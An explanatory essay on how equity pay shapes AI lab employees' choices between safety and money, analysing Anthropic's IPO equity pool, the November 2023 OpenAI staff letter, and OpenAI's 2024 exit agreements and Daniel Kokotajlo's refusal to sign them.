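# Measuring whether AI lab staff put safety ahead of the value of their shares

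## How staff are paid in shares, and what their choices can reveal

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Many of their staff believe the technology could do enormous harm, through misuse or loss of human control, and many say that preventing this matters more to them than anything else about the job. Most of them also own equity, meaning shares, or rights to shares or profits, received as part of their pay. At OpenAI and Anthropic, that equity is now worth a great deal. If a lab holds back a model or stops a line of research because it looks dangerous, the lab may earn less and its employees' shares may lose value. It is hard to find out how staff would choose between safety and the value of their shares just by asking them.

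Anthropic has told investors that safety can cost money. The company held its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public, in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), its prospectus warned that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. Anthropic also disclosed that safeguards against the theft of its models had delayed frontier training by more than a month. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. That duty has a practical effect only if these can conflict. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that opened the share sale, gives the public purpose as the responsible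 development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The priorities of staff matter to outsiders because employees see test results, incidents and release plans long before regulators or journalists do, and because they have leverage as workers whom a lab cannot easily replace. Fore noted in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic's filing described the competition for qualified staff as "exceptionally intense". Anyone who hopes that employees will speak up or refuse when a lab takes a dangerous step needs to know how much money they could lose by doing so, which depends on how their equity works.

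### From grant to cash

Equity pay begins with a grant, usually in one of two forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, so the holder gains only what the share is worth above that price. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a whole share once the employee has met certain conditions, typically a period of service. (For years OpenAI gave its staff rights to a slice of future profits instead.)

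At its listing, Anthropic had about 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion RSUs outstanding. EconoTimes valued them together at $232.5 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, or $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Headlines widely repeated that average, but it is a poor guide to what any one person has. Staff would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options, plus tax, and early hires hold far more than recent ones. Anthropic published only totals, not individual holdings. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited model-based estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, cited a count of at least 400 above $100 million. If the estimates are roughly right for a staff of 5,300, the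 median employee held about $10 million or less, under a quarter of the average.

Within a week of the listing, the share price had dropped well below $83, as Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (2026). Each $10 drop reduces the pool by about $28 billion.

The public figures for OpenAI cover the equity it hands out in a single year, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's total. In 2025 this averaged $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 employees, Fortune (2026) reported from figures in the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* put the total at 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, against an average of about 6% at 18 other technology companies. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, found total staff costs of £258 million for an average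 of 110 people in the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* split most of that into £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares, so roughly two-thirds of what OpenAI spent on its London staff was equity. Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in its parent company, Alphabet, whose value depends much less on any single decision about an AI model.

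Employees come to own granted equity over time, on a vesting schedule, and they lose any that hasn't vested when they leave. If a company grants 4,800 shares that vest monthly over four years, someone who resigns after two years keeps 2,400 and forfeits the rest. When Anthropic listed, none of the restricted stock units (RSUs) in its pool had met their service condition, so all of them still depended on employees staying. At $83 each, they came to about $85 billion, or an average of $16 million per employee.

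Many schedules start with a cliff, the first date on which any equity vests. If the schedule in the example had a twelve-month cliff, an employee who resigned after eleven months would keep no shares, while one who waited another month would keep 1,200. A cliff helps an observer because anyone who leaves before it gives up the whole grant. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns in September 2026, gave up his equity by leaving, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI has scrapped its six-month wait for vesting, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*, so a recruit who leaves OpenAI in the first half-year now gives up less than before.

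Employees of a private company can't easily sell their vested shares, because no open market exists for them, and they may owe tax on their equity before they can sell any of it. Labs ease this problem with tender offers, which are organised sales in which staff may sell shares to investors at a set price. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI has completed at least eight share sales in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. Anthropic ran its first tender offer in May 2025 and another in early 2026. The sums have grown quickly, and Сарычева's *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд* put a single OpenAI tender at $7 billion. Staff who sold in these rounds keep that money even if the share price later falls, so they risk less by annoying their employer than colleagues whose wealth is all in unsold shares.

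After a stock market listing, staff and other holders can rarely all sell at once, because a lockup bars them from selling for a time. Anthropic's lockup ends in stages. Fore wrote that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and that another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former staff, consultants and non-founder directors could sell up to 315 million shares at the start. More shares, including those of other holders, become eligible on set dates from 15 December 2026. So an employee who still held nine-tenths of their Anthropic stock at the beginning of December 2026 may have kept it out of faith in the company or because the lockup barred them from selling.

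### Saying and choosing

Stated preferences are what people say they would choose, while revealed preferences are what their actual choices imply they value. Anthropic asks about stated preferences when it recruits. Mills (2026), in an earlier *Scoop*, described a "culture interview" that every candidate goes through. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue, which fits a former employee's account that Anthropic suggests the questions without fully scripting them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has reportedly wondered whether newer staff join for the right reasons.

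The interview cannot settle his doubt, because a candidate who says "I would be fine with that" loses nothing by saying it and improves the odds of a job. For some engineering roles that job carries a base salary of $350,000 to $850,000 before any equity, and some applicants spend more than $4,000 on coaching to get through the process, according to Fore. An anonymous poster on the workplace site Blind admitted in the interview that worthless stock would make them unhappy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. That answer is probably more informative about the candidate than "I would be fine with that", since it put the job at risk.

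Real choices are also hard to interpret, because an observer has to work out what the alternatives were. People may leave a lab because a rival pays better, because they are exhausted, or because they want to found a company, and they may hold shares because of a lockup or a tax bill. A choice is the strongest evidence of a commitment when it is a costly signal, meaning an act that someone without the commitment would not take because they would lose too much by it. Resigning from a lab does not meet that test if the person has $50 million in the bank and an offer from a competitor, however strongly worded the resignation letter.

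### A rule for reading acts

A little arithmetic makes this more exact. Consider an employee who could do something for safety: refuse a task, go public, resign in protest. Let *a* be the money value that the person puts on the safety gain the act is meant to achieve. Let *p* be the chance that the act brings the gain about, over and above the chance that it would have come anyway. Let *C* be the net personal cost: forfeited equity, lost salary and damage to a career, less whatever the person gains by acting, such as a better offer elsewhere or relief at no longer taking part. The person acts if

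*p* × *a* > *C*.

Dividing by *p* gives *a* > *C*/*p*, so someone who acts shows that they value the gain at more than *C*/*p*. Doing nothing shows only that they value it at less than that, and they may still value it highly, because *C*/*p* can be extremely high.

If speaking up would cost an employee $1 million and have a 1% chance of improving safety, they must value the safety gain at more than $100 million for the expected benefit to exceed the cost. An employee who values the gain at $90 million stays quiet, because the expected benefit is $900,000. This employee cares about the gain ninety times as much as about the million dollars, but looks greedy to a critic. Inaction is weak evidence of greed whenever the chance of success is small, as it usually is for one employee among thousands.

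The table gives the value that a person must put on the gain before acting makes sense.

| Net personal cost | Chance of success 0.1% | Chance of success 1% | Chance of success 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| $1 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| $10 million | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |

Few employees could pay $100 million, so *a* is best understood as a rate of exchange. Someone whose *a* is $100 million would give up to $1 million for a 1% chance of the gain, or $100,000 for a 0.1% chance.

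Employees who protest can lose money on their shares in two ways, through a fall in the share price or by forfeiting unvested shares. If an employee with $10 million in vested shares argues inside the company for a pause that would cut the share price by 30%, the employee loses $3 million if the pause happens. At a 1% chance of success, the expected loss is $30,000, which raises the threshold by $3 million. If the same employee instead resigns in protest and forfeits $1 million in unvested shares, the loss is certain whether or not the company changes course, and it raises the threshold by $100 million. Vesting schedules should therefore deter ordinary staff from protesting far more than worry about the share price does. A chief executive who can order the pause has a chance of success close to one and forfeits no shares by giving the order, so the fall in the share price is nearly the whole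 cost. Fore cited an estimate that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held about $19.9 billion in shares at the offer price, so a 30% fall would cost each of them about $6 billion.

The rule simplifies real cases in important ways. It depends on the employee's own belief about *p*, which an observer seldom knows. Somebody who wrongly thinks that resigning has an even chance of stopping a project will give up $1 million to do so if stopping it is worth a little over $2 million to them, so a dramatic act may come from misplaced confidence as much as from deep concern. The same sum also matters more to some people than to others. A million dollars is a modest part of an early hire's fortune and perhaps everything a recent graduate has, and the rule treats both alike unless *C* accounts for the difference. Employees also sometimes act together, which raises the chance of success and lowers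 the risk to each of them, because a lab cannot punish most of its workforce. That is one reason to read the November 2023 letter by OpenAI staff, which had hundreds of signatures, differently from a lone resignation.

### Staff who see no conflict

All of this assumes that the employee thinks a slower or poorer lab would be safer, and many do not. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which it aims to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that labs compete on safety. The reasoning is roughly that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does, and that a careful lab at the front can set norms, do safety research on the best models and influence governments. On this view, staying at the front takes vast amounts of money, so the lab has to sell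 its products and keep its investors. A version for individuals adds that a safety-minded employee who resigns loses any say in what happens next and makes room for someone who cares less.

If an employee believes that leaving or slowing the company would make the world less safe, *p* × *a* in the decision rule is negative, and they would stay even if staying paid nothing. No amount of data on who stayed would let an observer distinguish them from a colleague who stays for $10 million in shares.

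Critics dispute the premises. Another competitor at the frontier may speed everyone up, and one careful employee may have little influence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. The dispute is sharpest over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build still more capable ones. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on it. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing as a statement that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If that reading is right, an employee who came to share the protesters' view would be asking the company to give up its core business plan, and would find it hard to keep believing that safety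 and the share price rise together.

Other cases are less clear. Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts as a result. It also limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest cyber capabilities. Both decisions seem to have sacrificed money for safety, but Mills pointed out that nobody could show they had reduced overall revenue, since Anthropic's Claude app rose to first place in the US app store charts after the military dispute.

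An employee who concludes that the lab's success is good for the world can keep both the job and the equity, and people are not reliable judges of why they find an argument convincing, though the argument may still be right. According to former employees who spoke to Nolan, the seven founders of Anthropic left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leadership took safety too lightly. They then built a company whose commercial success made each of them a billionaire many times over. Their history is equally consistent with sincerity and self-interest. Choices are better evidence when the two motives would lead to different actions. The argument for staying at the lab is a reason to keep the job but not to keep the shares for personal use, so greed cannot easily explain why an employee would stay and give up the money.

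### Five questions for any case

Letters, resignations, share sales and survey answers all run into the same difficulties, and five questions help to sort them.

1. Were safety and money opposed? The answer depends on what the person believed at the time. If they thought the lab's growth made AI safer, or if the safe choice also happened to be profitable, the act says little about which they put first.

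2. How much was at stake? What counts is the net cost, after any outside offer and any shares already sold, and set against the person's wealth. Vested equity that someone keeps on leaving is no part of the price of leaving, although reports of resignations often count it.

3. What is the denominator? This is the number of people who could have signed, left, sold or answered, against which to count those who did. Five departures mean one thing in a safety team of twenty and another in a company of 5,300. People whom a lockup barred from selling do not belong in the denominator for a sale.

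4. What else explains the act? Loyalty to colleagues, a quarrel with a manager, tax, fatigue and a rival's offer can all produce the same behaviour as a conviction about safety. So can the plain wish to go on doing interesting work among friends, which keeps people at labs whether or not they own a single share.

5. Did it change anything? A protest can be sincere and expensive and still leave the company's plans as they were. The answer therefore says little about motive. It bears on the staff check, the idea that employees restrain their own company on safety by speaking up, refusing, voting or leaving, and it also affects what later employees will do, because people who have watched a costly protest fail will put a lower *p* on the next one.

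## The November 2023 letter by OpenAI staff

On 20 November 2023 almost everyone at OpenAI signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed three days earlier. Many of the signers were waiting to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal had put in doubt, so the letter can be read as putting money ahead of safety. Evidence from a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026 can be used to test that reading against others.

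In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including its for-profit subsidiary, in which investors and staff had stakes. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that employees and investors had signed an agreement that the founding charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

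### From dismissal to return

At noon in California on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman he was fired. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Their public statement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he quit the company within hours. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reported that the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers had resigned by that night. Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman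 they would resign too.

On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday night Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had made interim chief executive, told a director she planned to bring back Altman and Brockman. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring both men and colleagues of theirs.

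The Information reported the staff letter at 6:49 on Monday morning, about six and a half hours after it reported Nadella's announcement. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* initially reported nearly 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to people with direct knowledge cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. This count is the source of the familiar 97% figure. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

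The directors held out for another day, willing to see whether staff would actually leave. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of the technology executive Bret Taylor, the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

### What the signers demanded

The signers wanted the current directors to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, then said more firmly that they would do so "imminently" if the board refused. None of the demands concerned a model, a safety test or the pace of development.

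The signers of the letter wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company" and lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They also said the board had told OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

Sutskever confirmed the substance of that last point under oath in October 2025. He said executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. According to him, Toner replied that it would be consistent, even more bluntly than the letter had put it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that for him the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no.

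Toner's answer is easier to defend than it sounds. A nonprofit that exists to make AI go well for humanity could in principle serve that purpose by closing its own company, and the undertaking staff had signed allowed for this. But she would have needed to explain why OpenAI had reached that point, and the people who heard her remark second-hand had no such explanation.

### The money at stake

Before the dismissal, investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reports that a tender in April 2023 had valued the company at $29 billion. The valuation had therefore roughly tripled in seven months. The investors had not yet paid for the shares, and *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) called the deal "as good as dead"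 without Altman.

A typical employee's potential loss depends on what would have happened to the company. Best of AI, summarising reporting by Business Insider, put equity packages at about $2 million over four years, on top of base salaries that typically started at $300,000. Suppose an employee halfway through such a package held $1 million in vested equity and $1 million in unvested equity, both valued at the tender price. A postponed sale would only have delayed the money. A fall back to the April valuation would have cost the employee about $1.3 million. If OpenAI had collapsed, the employee would have lost all $2 million, and some investors were already considering writing their stakes down to zero. Long-serving staff had much more to lose.

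Microsoft offered to make up some of this, but its public commitments came in stages. On Monday, when nearly everyone signed, the letter cited only Microsoft's assurance that there were positions for all OpenAI employees. On Tuesday, Scott publicly promised OpenAI staff a role at Microsoft "that matches your compensation", according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*. His post did not mention shares that staff already owned. Best of AI's summary refers to a verbal agreement to match compensation, which some employees thought Microsoft was unlikely to honour.

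Court evidence suggests that Microsoft had taken the cost seriously. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion, which GeekWire described as enough to match pay and unvested equity. That is about $32 million for each of 770 people, sixteen times the typical package. Either a few early employees held most of the unvested equity or the estimate also covered other costs. The estimate was internal, so signers on Monday morning could not have relied on it. The employee in the example might have hoped to recover the unvested million at Microsoft, but had no public promise covering the vested million.

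### The report that an investor helped with the draft

Shontell wrote on the Monday that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. She did not name the firm or a source, and hers appears to be the only report of the firm's involvement. Business Insider later reported that the letter was drafted by a group of long-serving employees with the most influence and the most money at stake. Both accounts could be true, since the employees could have written the letter with an investor's help.

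Investors certainly had a motive, since Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global wanted Altman back to protect their stakes, and some firms were exploring legal action against the board. But if staff had carried out their threat to move to Microsoft together, investors would have held shares in a company with almost no employees. Any investor who had a hand in the letter would have been betting that the board would give in. Even if Shontell's information was right, it concerns how the letter came about and does little to explain why some 700 other people signed it.

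### Why staff signed

Many employees had an obvious financial reason to sign, and one admitted it to Business Insider. This person said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that equity and "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. The timing also fits a financial motive. By Saturday, The Information reported, three former employees who had planned to sell in the tender no longer expected it to happen, or expected a lower price. The letter followed on Monday, and its demands would restore the conditions under which Thrive was willing to buy. Wccftech, also relaying Business Insider, reported that current and former employees called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff. A bluff fits the financial motive well, because actually leaving would have been a strange way to protect OpenAI shares.

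Money explains Friday night's resignations less well. Pachocki and the other researchers who resigned did so before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, when they could expect to forfeit whatever had not vested. They may have counted on Altman to start a new company, which venture capitalists were prepared to fund. But they still took a financial risk, and loyalty to Altman and Brockman is a more natural explanation than the tender offer. Their resignations don't show what they would have done if the board had raised a danger from AI.

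Most of the evidence that staff were defending the company and its mission comes from people who distrusted Altman and signed anyway. Sutskever had written the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and had thought that dismissing him was right. He testified at the 2026 trial that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Murati, who had supplied many of the screenshots in that memo, told the court that Altman was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She backed his return because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to a summary of her evidence by Particle.news (*Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*).

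Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the reason that bears most directly on safety. She told the jury that she signed the letter because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. According to Sarkari Forms, she also testified that Altman's return seemed the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". Her later conduct lends her account some weight. Piedmont Exedra reported that when OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024, she left because she saw no other role there doing the work she cared about.

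All this testimony came long after the event, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The witnesses had reputations to protect, and it is more comfortable to tell a jury that you wanted to save the company than that you wanted to save your shares. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not been concerned about losing his equity that weekend, but on his lawyer's instruction he would not say what it was then worth. He testified at trial that his stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to The American Bazaar.

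Even honest witnesses could not separate the safety motive from the financial one, because the collapse of OpenAI would have destroyed both the organisation and the equity. Campbell's safety argument and the anonymous employee's financial argument both supported signing the letter.

Employees may also have signed because of pressure from colleagues and managers. Best of AI's summary reports that many felt pressed to sign. Before the letter came out, many had posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, and Altman had answered several of them with heart emojis, so people could see who had joined in. The pressure must also have grown during the day as more people signed. About 270 employees had not signed when the list had 500 names, but only 23 were left when it reached 747, and an employee who expected Altman to win had good reason not to be among them.

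Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, did not sign the letter. He agreed that the board should have resigned, but objected that the letter did not call for the new board to be independent, although it did ask for two "lead independent directors". He also said there had been pressure to sign. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, officially over a leak that he disputes, and he says the company had questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #8* that if people who had refused to sign later faced retaliation, many of the signers had probably been protecting themselves. That is plausible for people who signed late on Monday, but less so for the first few hundred, who signed when Altman had just taken a job at another company and nobody knew whether he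 would be back.

The last explanation is that staff had no safety reason to weigh against other considerations. The board's statement did not mention safety. The letter's signers complained that the directors had never provided evidence for their allegations, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by PYMNTS. Senior executives also lacked an explanation. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and others gave the directors thirty minutes to explain themselves, resign or watch the executives quit. Courthouse News reported Nadella's testimony that he could not get clear answers from the board either. Meanwhile, staff may have heard a great deal from Altman's side. McCauley said in a deposition that the board had received reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

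The directors' own later accounts mostly support this explanation. Toner told the court there was "no one single cause", and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Safety was a factor too. Murati testified that Altman had not told the truth about whether a new model needed review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, which examines risky releases. But Sutskever had sent his memo only to the independent directors, by disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions vanish. Ordinary employees therefore could not have weighed the evidence in it.

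Staff had some hints that safety might have been behind Altman's dismissal. He and Sutskever had clashed over how fast to develop and commercialise AI, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, and anyone close to the research leadership might have known this. Shear had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI, and when he took the job he promised an independent investigation of the dismissal. Employees who wanted to know whether safety was the reason could have demanded that investigation before choosing a side. They instead demanded Altman's immediate return, perhaps because they thought the company would not survive until the investigation finished.

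Of the four explanations, the most important for judging staff priorities from the letter is that hardly any staff had reason to think keeping Altman out would make AI safer. A safety specialist like Campbell could believe it would make AI less safe. This undercuts the premise that staff faced a choice between safety and money. The other three motives probably all played a part, but nobody can now determine how much each contributed.

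### How little one signature reveals

Even if staff had faced a clear choice between safety and money, a signature rate of 97% would make it hard to tell individuals apart. If half of the 770 employees put safety first, half put money first, and all 23 people who did not sign came from the safety-first half, 362 of the 747 signers would still put safety first. Learning that someone signed would lower the chance that they put safety first from 50% to 48.5%. If only one employee in ten put safety first, the same assumption about the 23 would lower the chance from 10% to about 7%. Both figures assume that all 23 withheld their names to protest on behalf of safety, but some may have been on leave or asleep.

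The signers were also threatening to leave, which put much less of their money at risk than leaving. If the employee with $1 million in unvested equity thought the board had a one in five chance of holding out, signing with the intention of leaving carried an expected loss of $200,000. If Microsoft could be trusted to replace three-quarters of that equity, the expected loss fell to $50,000. Someone who was bluffing risked less than that, and the equity would have lost most of its value anyway once hundreds of colleagues had left. Offers from other employers reduced the expected loss further. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, offered on the Monday to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described him and Nadella as leading a "feeding frenzy" for OpenAI's staff.

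But if the letter succeeded, an employee would keep the full $2 million. The net personal cost of signing (*C* in the decision rule) was therefore probably negative for most people with equity, and an employee who cared nothing about safety had a good financial reason to sign. One name more or less among 747 could also hardly change the outcome. The effect of signing or refusing on a person's standing at work may have influenced the decision more than the shares or the mission did.

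One employee told Business Insider that staff would have gone to Microsoft if necessary and then left for other AI start-ups at the first opportunity, while others said that hardly anyone wanted to go. Neither claim was tested, because Altman returned on the Tuesday night and nobody had to carry out the threat.

Altman's return also saved the share sale. The Information reported that the Thrive-led group would still buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, at the $86 billion valuation, and expected to close in December. In February 2024, a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News said the sale was proceeding after a delay caused by his removal. Employees who wanted to sell had waited about two months longer than planned, for the same valuation that investors had offered before the dismissal.

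## OpenAI's exit agreements and the price of speaking out

The staff who signed the November 2023 letter threatening to quit OpenAI risked little by doing so. Six months later, it emerged that people who did quit and then criticised the company could lose millions of dollars. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), a Vox article published on 17 May, reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested.

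Technology employees treat vested equity much like salary already in the bank. Normally, someone who resigns forfeits only their unvested equity, whatever they say afterwards. OpenAI's exit agreements also put vested equity at risk, but only for people who wanted to keep the right to speak.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI staff held their equity as "units" in a holding company, whose incorporation documents Altman signed on 10 April 2023. Vox reported in a second article by Piper on 22 May 2024 that, under one clause, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A release is a promise not to bring legal claims, and employers often ask for one.

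When an employee left, OpenAI sent a termination letter that repeated the 60-day condition. The release that departing employees then had to sign did more than waive legal claims. It barred them from disparaging the company, with no end date, and included a secrecy clause so broad that acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it. Companies usually pay severance in exchange for such promises, but OpenAI offered only the equity that employees had already earned.

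In practice, people could have much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, OpenAI refused. When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned by email that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

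Most departing employees gave in and signed. One man declined the first agreement and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his units, but told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed, which would have left him with almost no way to sell the units. Under the incorporation documents, OpenAI had full discretion over who could sell in a tender offer and could reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero.

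The employee in the earlier example had $1 million in vested equity and $1 million in unvested equity. Resigning cost this person the unvested million. Refusing to sign the exit agreement, or signing it and then criticising OpenAI, put the vested million at risk too.

### OpenAI's reply and the release of former staff

After Piper's first article, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company said this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. On 18 May Altman admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He wrote that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month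 earlier.

The documents in Vox's second article cast doubt on the claim of ignorance. Kwon had signed a termination letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. All three signatures on the signature page of the incorporation documents were Altman's. These signatures don't prove that the executives knew the terms, since executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. In a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices (Fortune, 2025). Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

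OpenAI may well never have taken back any equity units, but it had no need to if the threat alone made nearly everyone comply.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to tell former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released past signers from theirs, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing "a majority" of past employees. The company was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. Piper pointed out that OpenAI had still not promised to let critics or people who refused to sign take part.

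### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

The story came out largely because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had never signed the agreement and so was free to talk about it. He had spent two years at OpenAI working on forecasting and policy research. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer believed the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

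TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was hard to value but probably came to at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this meant a family with $100 would have been left with $15 without the equity. If both figures are right, the family had about $2.35 million with the equity and $350,000 without it.

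"I got to keep my equity after all," he said later in 2024 on *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

Kokotajlo's refusal still counts as a sacrifice, because a choice can only reflect what the person believed at the time. If he thought he had an 80% chance of losing $2 million, refusing had an expected cost of $1.6 million, even though OpenAI later backed down. By the same logic, an employee who loses $2 million over a remark they thought was harmless has shown nothing about how much they would pay to speak.

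So it matters a good deal whether he really expected to lose the money. He has not published a probability, but the evidence suggests he expected to lose it. Before Piper's first article, when OpenAI had conceded nothing, he wrote on LessWrong of "the equity I gave up" and added that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that he had expected a small news story and some sympathy from people in AI safety. The uproar and the support from OpenAI's own staff surprised him.

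Other things he said on that podcast make the sacrifice look somewhat smaller. He turned down the money partly because he thought a transformation driven by superintelligent AI was likely by the end of the decade. Two million dollars is worth less to someone who expects that than to a colleague saving for a long retirement. He also said that after two years of OpenAI pay, the loss would have made basically no difference to his family's well-being. Even so, he and his wife took some time to decide and could have chosen to take the money.

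He was willing to give up the money to stay free to criticise OpenAI later, though he did not yet know what he would say. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether he might have done more good by signing, keeping the equity and spending it altruistically. Another replied that people who sign such agreements should not hold leading positions in AI safety, especially in policy, so his freedom was worth more than the money. Nobody can settle in general which choice does more good, so a colleague who signed and gave $2 million to safety research could have cared about safety just as much.

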